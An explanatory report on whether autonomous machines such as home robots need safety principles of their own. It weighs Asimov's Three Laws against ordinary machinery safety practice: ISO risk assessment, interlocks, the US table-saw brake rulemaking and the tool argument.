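# Do autonomous machines need safety principles of their own?

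## The question and the terms it needs

The dispute over whether autonomous machines need their own safety principles is about how far the ordinary rules for machinery extend. An autonomous machine selects its movements or tasks from what it senses, without a person choosing each one. With a table saw, a person sets it up, pushes the board through and switches it off. The saw can cut off a finger, and it does nothing to prevent that or to protect its own blade from nails in a board. Yet nobody proposes laws of conduct for saws. People rely instead on the manufacturer to fit a guard and on the user to learn to keep clear of the blade.

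Some people conclude that a robot is just another powerful machine and needs no such laws either, an inference from ordinary tools to robots called the tool argument. Others reply that a saw is tolerably safe only because a person decides where the blade meets the wood, and that this safeguard is lost when a robot makes such decisions itself.

### Asimov's Three Laws

The idea that a robot might carry laws of conduct comes from fiction. Isaac Asimov, an American science fiction writer, first stated his Three Laws of Robotics in full in "Runaround", a story in the March 1942 issue of the magazine *Astounding*. The First Law had already appeared alone in "Liar!" in May 1941, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*. In paraphrase, the Laws are these:

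1. A robot must not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey the orders people give it, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The ranking of the rules matters as much as their content. A robot ordered to walk into a furnace does so, because obedience outranks self-protection. It refuses an order to push a person in, because not harming people outranks obedience.

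The First Law also contains two duties, to avoid injuring people and to rescue them, which Asimov separated in a later story, "Little Lost Robot". Its robots keep destroying themselves in needless attempts to rescue the people they work beside from small, harmless doses of radiation, so their makers delete the duty to rescue. This solves the problem but creates a worse one, because a robot could now let go of a heavy weight above a person, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. People don't expect a saw to have any duty to rescue.

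Asimov thought of the Laws as engineering. In a 1980 essay quoted by Inside Science, a science news service, he wrote that a robot should meet safety standards "as any other machine should". Waldrop's *A Question of Responsibility* reports that he insisted his robots were "machines designed by engineers", with the Laws built into their brains as safeguards from the moment of construction. Both sides of the dispute can cite him, because the manufacturer installs his Laws as it would a blade guard, but unlike a blade guard they work by governing what the machine decides to do.

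### Tools, machinery and robots

In everyday speech, a tool is anything a person uses and directs to get a job done, including hammers and table saws. Safety law distinguishes machinery by its source of power. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) defines machinery as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined for a specific application and driven by something other than direct human or animal effort. (Hand-powered lifting gear also counts, as an exception.) The regulation covers machines that manufacturers place on the market from 20 January 2027, according to *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells risk-assessment software. The definition includes a table saw but not a hammer, so machinery law imposes many requirements on the saw and none on the hammer. Anyone who argues from "tools" to robots should therefore say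 which tools they mean.

The usual reference for robots is the vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Robotics* (2021) defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with "a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions them. It defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks without human intervention, based on the machine's current state and sensing. ISO treats autonomy as a matter of degree, which an assessor judges for a particular application by the quality of the machine's decisions and its independence from people. Under these definitions, an arm that a person steers from a distance is only a "robotic device". The vocabulary sets no threshold above which a robot becomes an autonomous one. The draft of the next edition, *Robotics* (2025), keeps the definitions of robot and autonomy unchanged.

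Autonomy comes in degrees, so it helps to ask who chooses a machine's movements and who chooses its tasks. The answers differ for the three examples used throughout this report.

The table saw is an ordinary powered tool. The fenced welding arm repeats a stored program on one car body after another in a factory. ISO would class it as an industrial robot because it is a reprogrammable arm with at least three axes of movement, but it has little autonomy, since a programmer fixed its path in advance. The mobile home robot has arms and moves around a house. When someone tells it to clear the table and make some tea, it works out the steps for itself. In ISO's vocabulary it is a service robot, a class whose household tasks include cooking, cleaning, and handling or serving items.

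| | Table saw | Fenced welding arm | Mobile home robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the movements | The person at the saw | A programmer, in advance | The robot, from what it senses |
| Who chooses the tasks | The same person | The programmer | A person in outline, by speech; the robot supplies the steps |
| Where people are while it runs | Beside the blade | Outside the fence | In the same rooms |
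| Main sources of injury | The spinning blade | The heavy arm, hot metal | The arm, the moving body, and whatever the robot is carrying |

European legislators had machines further along this scale in mind when they wrote the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023). Its preamble describes recent machinery that depends less on human operators. This machinery works on defined tasks in structured surroundings, but it can learn new actions there and become more autonomous. The legislators expect later machines to cope with unstructured places such as construction sites, and a private house is surely another such place.

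The regulation's special provisions for these machines refer to both "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and "varying levels of autonomy". Learning and autonomy are separate traits, though they often occur together. A home robot whose software never changes after it leaves the factory still plans its own work, and a welding arm might tune its settings from experience while a programmer chooses every path.

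The home robot fits the existing categories badly in other ways. The definition of machinery requires a specific application, and "whatever the household asks for" is hardly specific, although a manufacturer could list the intended jobs. According to the summary in AI Standards Hub's *Safety of machinery* (2021), ISO's technical report on machine learning in machinery covers systems designed to act within specific limits and excludes those meant to go beyond those limits with unpredictable effects. The home robot might also fall outside the European regulation. The European Union exempts household appliances for domestic use if its rules on low-voltage or radio equipment already cover them, and it is arguable whether a machine that cooks and carries is an appliance. Cars are also exempt because they have their own approval system.

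### Harm, hazard and risk

Three words that mean much the same in conversation have separate meanings in machinery safety. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the basic standard on the subject, gives the usual definitions:

- Harm is physical injury or damage to health.
- A hazard is a potential source of harm.
- Risk is the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be.

A saw's blade is a hazard whether or not anyone is in the workshop. When someone stands at the saw, they are exposed to that hazard, which ISO calls a hazardous situation. The risk depends on how likely the blade is to touch them and how bad the cut would be. A fence around a welding arm lowers the risk because people seldom get within reach, but the hazard is unchanged because the arm is just as heavy and moves just as fast.

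ISO distinguishes hazards that are present throughout normal use, such as a moving part, from those that appear unexpectedly, such as a machine starting unintentionally. A designer can list most hazards of both kinds for the saw and the welding arm before they leave the factory. This is harder for the home robot because the designer does not know what it will pick up. Its arm may be light and slow enough to be nearly harmless when empty, but the same arm could burn someone when holding a pan of hot oil.

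Designers must also consider what ISO calls reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the designer did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. An example is reaching past a saw guard to free a jammed offcut. For a machine that takes spoken requests, such misuse covers much of what people, including children, might say to it.

ISO's standard does not cover damage to property, domestic animals or the environment, so a home robot that killed a pet would have caused no harm by its definition. The European Union also protects animals and property "where appropriate", and has designers consider the psychological stress of working with a machine. Asimov's notion of harm was broader still. The robot in "Liar!" breaks down because anything it tells the people around it, or keeps from them, will hurt them. Someone who says that a robot must do no harm may mean any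 of these, and the broader the meaning, the less of that harm a guard or a fence can prevent.

ISO is revising the standard, but the 2010 edition still applies. IBF Solutions reports that ISO's members voted down the second draft in late 2025 and that a third went out for comment in the summer of 2026. The definitions of harm, hazard and risk look settled, since the rejected second draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), repeats them unchanged even as it extends the standard's scope to the effects of artificial intelligence and machine learning on machinery safety.

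### Four meanings of "safety principle"

Much of the disagreement about robots arises because people use the word "principle" for four different things. Someone can consistently think that autonomous machines need a new principle in one sense but not in another.

**An aim** is a result that designers should try to bring about. The European Union says that protective measures for all machinery should aim to eliminate any risk over the machine's foreseeable lifetime, from transport to scrapping. An engineer might think home robots need no different aim, because a burn does the same harm whichever machine causes it, but still want a new technical requirement that limits a robot's speed while it carries hot liquid.

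**A procedure for designers** sets out what they must do and in what order. Under the regulation's three-step method, a manufacturer must first remove hazards, then protect people against those that remain, then tell users about the risks left over. A robot company might accept an addition to the procedure, such as a new risk assessment after every change to the software that plans the robot's work. The same company might oppose any new technical requirement, arguing that nobody yet knows which ones would help.

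A **technical requirement** is a property that the finished machine must have and that an inspector can check. For example, if a machine has a movable guard with an interlock, its dangerous functions must not start until the guard is closed, and opening the guard must trigger a stop command. A factory owner can insist on such an interlock for the gate in the welding arm's fence and still think it absurd to give the arm a behavioural rule about the people on the other side, because the interlock already prevents the arm from moving while the gate is open.

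**A behavioural rule** is a rule the machine itself applies when deciding what to do, like Asimov's Laws. If a small child asks the home robot for the bread knife, a designer may want the robot to recognise the situation and refuse, which requires a behavioural rule. But the designer may have reached that conclusion through the ordinary procedure, by listing the child's request as foreseeable misuse, and so see no need for a new procedure.

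The distinction between a technical requirement and a behavioural rule is the hardest of these to maintain. A manufacturer could keep a robot out of a nursery in two ways. It could install a separate circuit that cuts power to the wheels at the nursery door, whatever the robot was planning. Or it could give the planning software the instruction "stay out of the nursery" and rely on the robot to take account of it. The circuit meets a technical requirement without any behavioural rule, while the instruction is a behavioural rule and works only as well as the planning software does.

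The European Union requires that the control system of self-evolving, autonomous machinery not cause the machine to act beyond "its defined task and movement space". A manufacturer might achieve that by either route. Another requirement seems to leave manufacturers less choice. Where relevant, designers must adapt such machines to respond to people appropriately and to communicate what they are about to do and why. The manufacturer is responsible for this, and an inspector can check the result, but a home robot seems unlikely to meet the requirement without some rule about how to behave around people.

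A rule counts as behavioural if it works through the machine's own choices, whatever form its makers give it. It need not be a sentence that the machine reads. Characters in Asimov's stories often point out that the Laws exist in a robot's brain as mathematics, and that the familiar wording is only a translation for humans.

### Three views

Three positions on the question recur, and the four meanings help to tell them apart.

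- **No principles of their own.** Autonomous machines are machinery like any other, and the aims, procedures and technical requirements that already govern machinery are enough for them.
- **The same principles, with added requirements.** The aims and the basic procedure carry over, but autonomy breaks assumptions behind the existing technical requirements, so designers must meet further ones.
- **Rules on the machine's own choices.** A machine that decides what to do needs behavioural rules as well, because guards, fences and stop buttons cannot cover everything it might decide.

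## How ordinary machinery is made safe

The three views disagree about whether existing machinery practice is enough for autonomous machines. The central idea of that practice is that whoever makes or owns a machine must make it safe. This idea took a long time to displace the older one that careful workers don't get hurt.

### From careful workers to safer machines

In Britain the change began with the *Factories Act 1844*, which took effect that year on 1 October. The Act required factory owners to fence dangerous machinery securely and made it a crime not to. It also barred children and young people from cleaning mill machinery while it was moving. UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation* describes it as in effect the country's first health and safety act.

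Mill owners resisted, particularly over the rotating shafts that carried power to the machines. In 1854 a deputation of manufacturers argued that these shafts posed little danger to "prudent persons". Charles Dickens's magazine *Household Words* replied that about forty people a year were dying so that owners could avoid a little trouble and expense. In 1855 it quoted a factory manager who thought that owners could and should enclose every shaft. Both passages are available on Dickens Journals Online.

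Factory owners won a partial victory in 1856, according to the encyclopedia article *Factory bill*. A court had just ruled that they had to fence even shafts well above head height. A new Act limited the duty to parts that women, young people and children were likely to touch, and no longer required fencing to protect adult men.

An Act of 1878 extended the law to almost all manufacturing, and inspectors began advising employers on better fencing and accident prevention, according to the Science Museum Group's *Ministry of Labour (H.M. Factory Inspectorate)*. By the 1990s Europe had a general standard for machine designers. Its terms, listed in NSAI's *I.S. EN 292-1:1993* (1993), already included risk reduction by design, safeguarding and information for use, the three steps of today's three-step method.

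### Risk assessment, step by step

The basic standard on machinery safety is ISO 12100. The rejected second draft of its revision, ISO (2025), gives the fullest recent description of the standard's procedure. The edition in force has the same main steps, as summarised in iTeh Standards' *EN ISO 12100:2010* (2010).

The designer starts by describing the machine's limits, which include what it is for, who will use it and with what training, and who else may come near it, such as visitors and children. They also include how far its parts can move, how long the parts will last, and what materials it will process. The later steps depend on this description, because a designer can only look for hazards in uses and movements that somebody has thought of.

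The limits must also cover foreseeable misuse, which includes more than recklessness. ISO's examples include reflexes when something goes wrong, lapses of attention, choosing the easiest way to do a task, and pressure to keep a machine running. Illegal use and behaviour that nobody could readily predict fall outside the assessment. Designers must also consider why people might defeat a safeguard, perhaps because it slows the work or makes some job impossible, and by this reasoning a guard that people keep removing is badly designed.

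Next, the designer lists the hazards in every phase of the machine's life and in every job people do on it, including clearing jams, cleaning and repair. The list covers hazards when the machine works as intended and when it malfunctions, for example because of a broken part or a software error. The 2025 draft adds unintended "self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence to the examples of malfunction.

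For each hazard, the designer then estimates how severe the harm could be and how probable it is. The probability depends on how often people come near the hazard, how likely a dangerous event is, and whether someone could still avoid the harm once it begins. A person can step away from a slowly closing press but not from a blade that cuts at once. ISO warns that an accident-free record does not prove that the risk is low. It also recommends prioritizing risk reduction over precise estimates.

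The designer must then judge whether the risk is tolerable. ISO defines tolerable risk as the level society currently accepts in a given context, with the law as a minimum standard. This is partly a value judgment, so two competent engineers with the same figures could disagree.

If the risk is too high, the designer reduces it by the three-step method:

1. Change the design to remove the hazard or weaken it, for example by narrowing a gap until no finger fits, or by limiting the force, weight or speed of a moving part.
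2. Protect people from what remains, with guards or with devices that detect a person and stop the machine.
3. Tell users about the risks left over, through instructions, warnings and recommended training.

The order reflects how reliable each kind of measure is. An arm designed to be light and slow stays that way, but guards can fail or be removed, and people may ignore instructions. ISO therefore forbids designers from relying on training or warnings where a design change or a safeguard is feasible. Designers must also weigh cost, but it ranks last, after safety, the machine's ability to do its job, and ease of use.

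After each safety measure, the designer checks whether the risk is now low enough and whether the measure has created a new hazard. An automatic feeder keeps hands away from a blade, but it can trap someone who reaches in to clear a fault. The designer then repeats the procedure for the new hazard and stops only when the remaining risks are tolerable.

### Interlocks and lockout

The fenced welding arm shows how the second step works in a factory. Where nobody needs to reach in during normal work, ISO calls for a fixed guard, which people cannot remove without tools. People who had to go in often would soon stop putting a fixed guard back, so for them the designer fits a gate with an interlock, which stops the arm when someone opens the gate. If the arm takes time to stop, a lock can hold the gate shut until the danger has passed.

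Closing the gate does not normally restart the arm, because someone may still be inside the fence. A person has to give a separate start command from a place that nobody inside can reach. Interlocks have their own standard, ISO 14119. Its new edition specifies requirements for gates that people can pass through, according to Drives and Controls' *New Edition of ISO 14119 Describes the State of the Art* (2025).

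An interlock suits short visits, but for repairs workers use lockout, which means cutting off a machine's power and locking it off before anyone works on it. A mechanic opens the main switch, puts a padlock on it and keeps the key, so that a colleague who doesn't know about the repair cannot start the machine. The mechanic then deals with stored energy, since a hydraulic line may still be under pressure and a raised arm may still fall. To make this possible, ISO requires designers to provide a reliable way to disconnect the electricity supply and a marked way to release pressure from any part that holds it after disconnection.

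Lockout does not depend on the machine's control system. A software error cannot move an arm that has no power and cannot fall, so the mechanic does not need to know what the program would have done.

### The table saw as a worked example

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has studied table saws for more than twenty years and published much of what it learned with a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal. These findings make it possible to apply the whole procedure to table saws.

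**Limits.** The saw is for straight cuts in wood and similar materials. The user lays a board on the table and pushes it into the blade along a guide. Users include professionals and hobbyists. A portable bench saw lasts 10 years on average, and a heavy cabinet saw lasts 24.

The main hazard is the spinning blade. Another is kickback, in which the board suddenly moves and the operator loses control of it, and the operator's hand may then fall into the blade. Kickback can happen when the two halves of a partly cut board close up and pinch the blade. Operators can also be hurt through foreseeable behaviour, such as brushing away sawdust while the blade is still spinning after switch-off, or wearing a glove that the blade can catch.

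US hospital emergency departments treated an estimated 30,000 injuries from contact with table saw blades in 2021, including 3,400 amputations. Using 2017 data, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) estimated 49,176 injuries a year when it included those treated elsewhere, such as in doctors' offices. That is roughly one injury a year for every 167 of the about 8.2 million saws in use. The operator's hands are near the blade on every cut, and the harm is sudden and often permanent. The CPSC preliminarily judged that the risk may be unreasonable.

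**Changes to the design.** Design changes cannot remove the hazard, because any blade that cuts wood can also cut a finger. A riving knife, a curved metal plate behind the blade, makes one kind of accident less likely by keeping the two halves of the board apart so that they cannot pinch the blade. It could count as a design change or a safeguard, but either way it works without any action by the user, as long as the user leaves it on.

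A push stick, which moves the end of the board past the blade in place of the user's fingers, is also hard to classify. ISO lists push-rods among the design measures that keep people away from a hazard. But a loose stick for a home saw protects only users who remember to pick it up, so it belongs in the same category as instructions.

**Safeguards.** A table saw's guard covers the blade and leaves openings so that the user can see the cut. Since January 2010 the US voluntary standard has required a modular guard, which attaches to the riving knife. Users still sometimes take it off, either for a better view or because certain cuts are impossible with it on. The Power Tool Institute, a manufacturers' association, analysed 299 accidents from 2007 to 2015 and found that 35 percent involved saws with modular guards. More than half of those users had removed the guard before the accident.

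**Warnings** come last because they depend on people behaving consistently even when tired or under stress. The CPSC wrote in the Federal Register that warnings are most suitable as a supplement to redesign and guarding.

The evidence on whether the modular guard reduced injuries is mixed. A CPSC study of injuries in 2017 found that the risk of blade contact was about seven times higher on saws that did not meet the guard standard than on saws that did. Yet the CPSC's estimates for 2010 to 2021 show no significant decline in injuries, even as the newer saws came to dominate the market. The annual estimates have a margin of error of about 6,000 injuries, so a modest benefit could go undetected, but a sevenfold reduction in risk probably would not. The CPSC suggested that careful people may have been more likely to buy the newer saws, which would make the guard seem more effective than it is.

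Since guards come off and a serious risk remains, under the procedure the designer must go back and look for another measure. One such measure is a brake that detects skin. The saw puts an electrical signal on the blade, and a finger touching the blade changes the signal, which triggers the brake. On saws made by SawStop, the company that brought the idea to market, the brake stops the blade and the blade's momentum drops it out of the way. Bosch's version pulled the blade down with an explosive charge. A newer system from the Felder Group senses a hand before it touches the blade and uses electromagnets to retract the blade within milliseconds.

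CPSC staff tested the SawStop and Bosch brakes by driving an artificial finger into the blade at one metre per second. The cuts were between 1.5 and 2.8 millimetres deep. Cuts deeper than about 4 millimetres tend to need complex treatment, and the proposed rule set the limit at 3.5 millimetres because the artificial finger had no outer skin layer. SawStop reported more than 7,000 real activations without a severe injury. However, the cut deepens in proportion to the hand's speed, so a hand that kickback pulls in very fast may still need surgery.

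The designer must then ask what new problems the brake creates. Members of the public told the CPSC that users might grow careless, or switch the brake off after false alarms. The CPSC replied that it could not predict whether people would take less care. But it thought few would bypass a device that does not interfere with normal work, since interference is the main reason people take guards off.

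### The proposed US rule on saw brakes

The inventors of the SawStop brake petitioned the CPSC in April 2003 to require such systems. The commission opened a rulemaking in 2011, proposed a rule in 2017 and issued the revised proposal in November 2023. It let manufacturers choose the technology as long as their saws limited the depth of cut to 3.5 millimetres. Separate attempts to add a similar requirement to the voluntary standard failed in ballots in 2015 and 2016.

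The CPSC expected the rule to prevent or lessen 49,176 injuries a year and to bring annual net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion, according to the Federal Register. It also expected the cheapest bench saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more. Many woodworkers, including some who already owned a SawStop, objected that buyers should decide for themselves whether the protection was worth the money. Others feared a monopoly, because SawStop held key patents and had used them to keep Bosch's saw out of the US market.

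The SBA Office of Advocacy, the government's advocate for small businesses, was also critical. Its *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024) called the analysis of the rule's effects on small firms deficient and asked for a new one. The office had earlier suggested letting manufacturers keep selling saws without the brake if they also offered a model with it.

In August 2025, under new leadership, the CPSC announced it would drop the proposal. Its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, said the agency would not spend resources on rules that reduce consumer choice or favour foreign competitors. According to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'*, the Federal Trade Commission also recommended rolling the proposal back, over the objections of the National Consumers League. The withdrawal appeared in the Federal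 Register (2025) on 29 September, and any future rule would have to start with a new proposal. The brake therefore remains optional in the United States.

Some saws do protect people, unlike the saw in the tool argument, and the CPSC came close to requiring all saws to do so. But the brake only reacts to a signal in a fixed way. The requirement was technical and could be tested in a laboratory, and nobody proposed a behavioural rule.

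### Safety functions and performance levels

A brake or an interlock helps only if it works when needed. Engineers call such a part of the control system a safety function if its failure would immediately increase the risk. A separate standard, ISO 13849-1, covers how reliable these functions must be. DGUV, the association of German accident insurers, describes this standard as a second stage after the risk assessment under ISO 12100.

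The gate interlock on the welding arm has three parts: a switch that senses whether the gate is open, logic that interprets the signal, and an output that cuts the arm's power. A failure is dangerous if it lets the arm keep moving when the gate opens, as when an electrical contact sticks closed. A broken wire that stops the arm unnecessarily is a nuisance but not dangerous.

The designer first works out how reliable the function must be. A chart from Certifico bases this on three questions: whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed to the hazard rarely or often, and whether they could avoid the harm. A blow from the welding arm could kill, and someone standing beside it could hardly avoid being hit. The function must therefore meet level d if people rarely enter the fenced area, or level e if they enter often.

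These letters are performance levels. According to IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, they grade how well the safety-related parts of a control system perform a safety function in foreseeable conditions. The bands below come from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, and the last column converts them for a machine that runs 4,000 hours a year.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One dangerous failure in about |
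|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 to 25 machine-years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 25 to 83 machine-years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 83 to 250 machine-years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 250 to 2,500 machine-years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 2,500 to 25,000 machine-years |

Suppose the arm's interlock has a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which puts it in level d. The arm runs two eight-hour shifts a day, 250 days a year, or 4,000 hours a year.

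5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour × 4,000 hours per year = 2 × 10⁻³ failures per year

That is one dangerous failure in 500 machine-years, so a company with 500 such arms should expect about one a year. Injuries will be much rarer than failures, because a failure injures someone only if they open the gate and rely on the interlock before anyone notices the fault.

To reach such low rates, designers can use two switches, so that one still works if the other fails, and have the control system check both continually, so that a first failure does not go unnoticed. ISO warns that a single cause, such as electrical interference, can disable both switches at once, and suggests using two different designs or technologies to avoid this. Designers also prefer parts that usually fail in a known way, so that they can predict what a failure will do to the machine.

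A performance level covers only failures of the safety function. It does not cover harm without a fault, meaning injury by a machine in which every part worked as designed, such as a saw without a brake that cuts off a finger. It also does not show whether the designer chose the right safety function. An interlock that almost never fails is still useless if people can climb over the fence.

### Four assumptions behind the practice

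**The designer knows the machine's possible movements.** Without that knowledge, nobody could decide where to put the welding arm's fence. Ordinary machines don't fit this assumption perfectly. The designer knows exactly how a saw blade moves, but not where kickback will send the board, and ISO lists loss of control as a foreseeable problem with hand-held and mobile machines. But the designer can still name such events in advance and roughly describe their effects.

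**People can be kept away from the danger zone, or contact can be made harmless.** The fence keeps people away from the welding arm during normal production, and lockout makes the arm harmless during repairs. The table saw fits this assumption poorly. The user feeds the wood by hand, the guard can't be used for some cuts, and any contact with the blade causes injury if the saw has no brake. Because table saws are in common use, this poor fit leads to tens of thousands of injuries a year.

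**A safe state exists.** A safe state is a condition, usually standing still without power, in which the machine cannot hurt anyone. A saw reaches it once the blade has stopped. Losing power does not by itself make a machine holding a heavy load safe, so ISO requires the designer to ensure that the load stays up or comes down safely. Vehicles fit the assumption even less well, because they need working brakes and steering to reach a safe state. For mobile farm machinery, *Mobile machinery*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, calls for brakes and steering that can still bring the vehicle to a safe standstill after a power failure.

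**A person chooses the task.** The designer's list of intended uses and foreseeable misuses covers what people might do with the machine. ISO defines a task as something that people do on or near a machine, which excludes any task that the machine sets itself. Ordinary machines fit this assumption well. A welding arm begins each cycle without anyone pressing a button, and ISO acknowledges that such a start can surprise an operator, but a programmer chose the cycle and wrote every movement in it.

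## The case that autonomous machines need no principles of their own

People who hold this view generally think the law already forbids selling dangerous robots, because a manufacturer's duty to reduce risk is the same whether a person or a program chooses the machine's movements. Suppose a home robot scalds someone. The injured person will want to know who built the robot, who was in charge of it and what those people failed to do, just as someone scalded by a faulty kettle would. On this view, separate principles for robots would add nothing useful and might give the manufacturer an excuse.

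People often support this view by comparing robots to tools, but the comparison has led to opposite conclusions. Asimov held that every good tool already satisfies the Three Laws, while the tool argument starts from the observation that tools break those laws all the time.

### Asimov's laws of tools

*Asimov's Robots Live On Twenty Years After His Death* (Brown, 2012) recounts that the pulp magazines Asimov read as a boy showed robots turning on their creators, and that he preferred sympathetic ones. In the 1980 essay where he held robots to the safety standards of any other machine, probably *The Word I Invented* (*The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, October 1980), Asimov explained that he did not want a robot to be sympathetic just because it happened to be nice. His robots were sympathetic "because they couldn't help it".

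A year later he extended the idea to tools in a short guest commentary for a home-computing magazine, Compute!'s *Isaac Asimov And The Three Laws* (1981). The Laws apply "to every tool that human beings use", he wrote, and he worked through the example of a knife:

1. A knife must be safe to use, so it has a handle.
2. It must do its job, so it has a sharp edge, provided that the edge is safe.
3. It must stay intact while cutting, so its maker chooses a tough material, provided that the toughness doesn't make it less safe or less effective.

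Asimov found the same ranking of safety, effectiveness and durability in the United States Constitution, and recommended it for decisions about diet, exercise and work. People sometimes asked him whether the Laws would govern robots once robots could choose how to behave. He answered that they would, because rational people had no other way to deal with robots "or with anything else", though he added, sadly, that people are not always rational.

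The knife is the only tool in Asimov's 1981 essay. Longer lists of examples attributed to him differ from copy to copy. An older copy of the Wikipedia article *Three Laws of Robotics* has knives, swords and grenades, while other versions have hammers and screwdrivers. The article's editors may have added some of these examples.

To make the comparison work, Asimov had to change the Laws. He replaced obedience with effectiveness, dropped the duty to rescue people, and moved the remaining duties from the object to its maker. For a knife, safety, usefulness and durability are aims, and the handle, edge and hard steel are technical requirements that a buyer can check in the shop. The robots' Laws are rules of behaviour. Asimov moved from design principles to behavioural rules when he answered the question about robots that choose, but the knife comparison doesn't support that step. Someone could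 agree with everything he wrote about knives and still conclude that a robot needs a light arm and good brakes, with no laws in its software.

### The tool argument, step by step

By Asimov's standard, a table saw without a modern brake breaks the First Law when it cuts a finger and the Third when it hits a nail, and it follows the Second without the exception that protects people. Written out in full, the tool argument goes like this:

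1. Ordinary tools injure people and do nothing to protect their users or themselves.
2. No tool contains laws of conduct.
3. Society manages the harm that tools do without special safety principles.
4. A robot is a tool, and it resembles other tools in every way that matters for safety.
5. Therefore robots need no special safety principles.

Many tools protect the people who use them. A fuse is a strip of metal that melts when too much current flows, which breaks the circuit before the wiring can overheat and start a fire. On many snowblowers, a deliberately weak shear pin connects the blades to the drive shaft. When a stone jams the blades, the pin snaps, and the owner replaces a cheap pin instead of a gearbox. A ground-fault interrupter compares the current flowing out to an electrical tool with the current flowing back. If even a few thousandths of an ampere are missing, that current may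 be passing through a person, so the device cuts the power within a fraction of a second.

Correcting this premise barely weakens the "no special principles" view and may even strengthen it. The fuse, the pin and the interrupter protect without making decisions. Each reacts to one physical quantity in a fixed way, as the saw's skin-detecting brake does, and an engineer can test it on a bench. Someone who thinks that robots need only technical requirements can point to these devices as models. However, the designer of such a device must know in advance which quantity signals danger. Missing current is a good sign of a fault, but a home robot cannot determine from current or force whether it is handing a knife to a cook or a toddler.

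Tools' lack of laws of conduct is poor evidence about robots, because a saw makes no choices for such laws to govern. Similarly, we can't conclude that drivers don't need a licence because passengers don't. To learn about machines that make choices, one has to study such machines.

The history of machinery counts against the claim that society manages without special principles. Since British mills began fencing their machinery, harm caused by tools has led people to write safety principles.

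A supporter can revise the premise to say that general principles were enough and no machine needed its own. This is closer to the truth, though machinery practice also includes many rules for particular machines and devices, such as the standards for saw guards and interlocks. When existing measures handled a new machine's hazard badly, engineers and legislators often wrote new technical requirements for that machine while keeping the aims and basic procedure.

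The word "manages" is also generous, because it can mean that people have reduced the harm as far as is reasonable, or only that they have got used to it. The long dispute over saw brakes shows how much the two can differ. Even if society tolerates a certain number of saw injuries, it might not tolerate the same number from a machine that moves around a nursery, because the people at risk there have not chosen to use it.

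The argument depends most on the premise that robots resemble tools in every relevant way. This premise assumes that a person directs each movement. Someone using a saw stops pushing when they notice a knot in the wood or a child entering the workshop. Because this attention is not part of the saw, people can easily credit the saw with safety that its user supplies. When a machine selects its own movements, the user's attention is lost unless the designer finds a replacement.

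Finally, the conclusion has several meanings, and the premises support only some of them. That tools have no laws of conduct suggests, at most, that robots can do without behavioural rules. It gives no reason to reject a new technical requirement. An argument that moves from "saws have no Three Laws" to "robots need no further regulation" changes the meaning of "principle" partway through.

### Robert Sawyer's forecast

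Some people reject laws for robots because they think nobody will ever build such laws in. In *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, the science fiction writer Sawyer (1991) observed that the world already had many computers and robots, and that none contained even the rudiments of the Laws. He expected this to continue because developing artificial intelligence is a business, and businesses, he argued, care little for fundamental safeguards. He cited the tobacco, car and nuclear industries, which had all resisted safeguards imposed from outside. He also argued that the military funds much robotics research, partly to get machines that can harm people, and so would be unlikely to accept a general ban on harming them.

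Sawyer predicts what companies and armies will do, which leaves open whether the safeguards are needed. Resistance to a safeguard is weak evidence that it is pointless. Mill owners resisted fencing their machinery too, and all three of the industries Sawyer cites now operate under extensive safety or health regulation. If he is right about the motives of business, that suggests governments will have to require the safeguards.

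Sawyer also argued that artificial intelligence is arriving gradually, so there is no obvious moment to start imposing laws on it. He gave the example of Eliza, an early computer program that imitated a psychotherapist. Nothing in its logic kept it from reopening old mental wounds. He asked who would decide which later program needed safeguards if Eliza was too primitive to need them.

A good argument for keeping existing machinery practice is that risk assessment does not depend on a threshold of intelligence, so nobody has to decide whether a robot is intelligent enough to be covered. A special code for autonomous machines would need such a threshold, and ISO's vocabulary does not provide one.

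### The oven and its cook

*Robot ethics and bad workmen* (Loughlin, 2011), an editorial in the journal *Industrial Robot*, comes closest to the tool argument in the robotics press. Loughlin was responding to ethical rules for roboticists that Alan Winfield, a British robotics professor, had proposed. He agreed with Winfield that nobody could implement Asimov's Laws for the foreseeable future, but he doubted that rules for roboticists would achieve much either. He asked why anyone should treat robots or roboticists differently from an oven and a cook, a computer-controlled machine tool and a machinist, or a greenhouse control system and a gardener.

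These examples are better than they first appear because they involve different amounts of human direction. The cook sets the oven and checks the food. The machine tool follows a stored program, much as the fenced welding arm does. The greenhouse system senses conditions and adjusts them across acres of glass while the gardener is elsewhere. No person chooses each adjustment, yet nobody thinks the system needs laws of conduct. So a machine doesn't need special principles merely because no person directs it from moment to moment.

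The greenhouse system differs from a home robot in how little it can do. It can open a vent or turn up the heating, and its designer can list every action and its likely effects. A home robot may pick up anything in the kitchen and carry it anywhere in the house. The tool comparison therefore works well for machines that act alone within a short list of actions, and gets weaker as the list grows.

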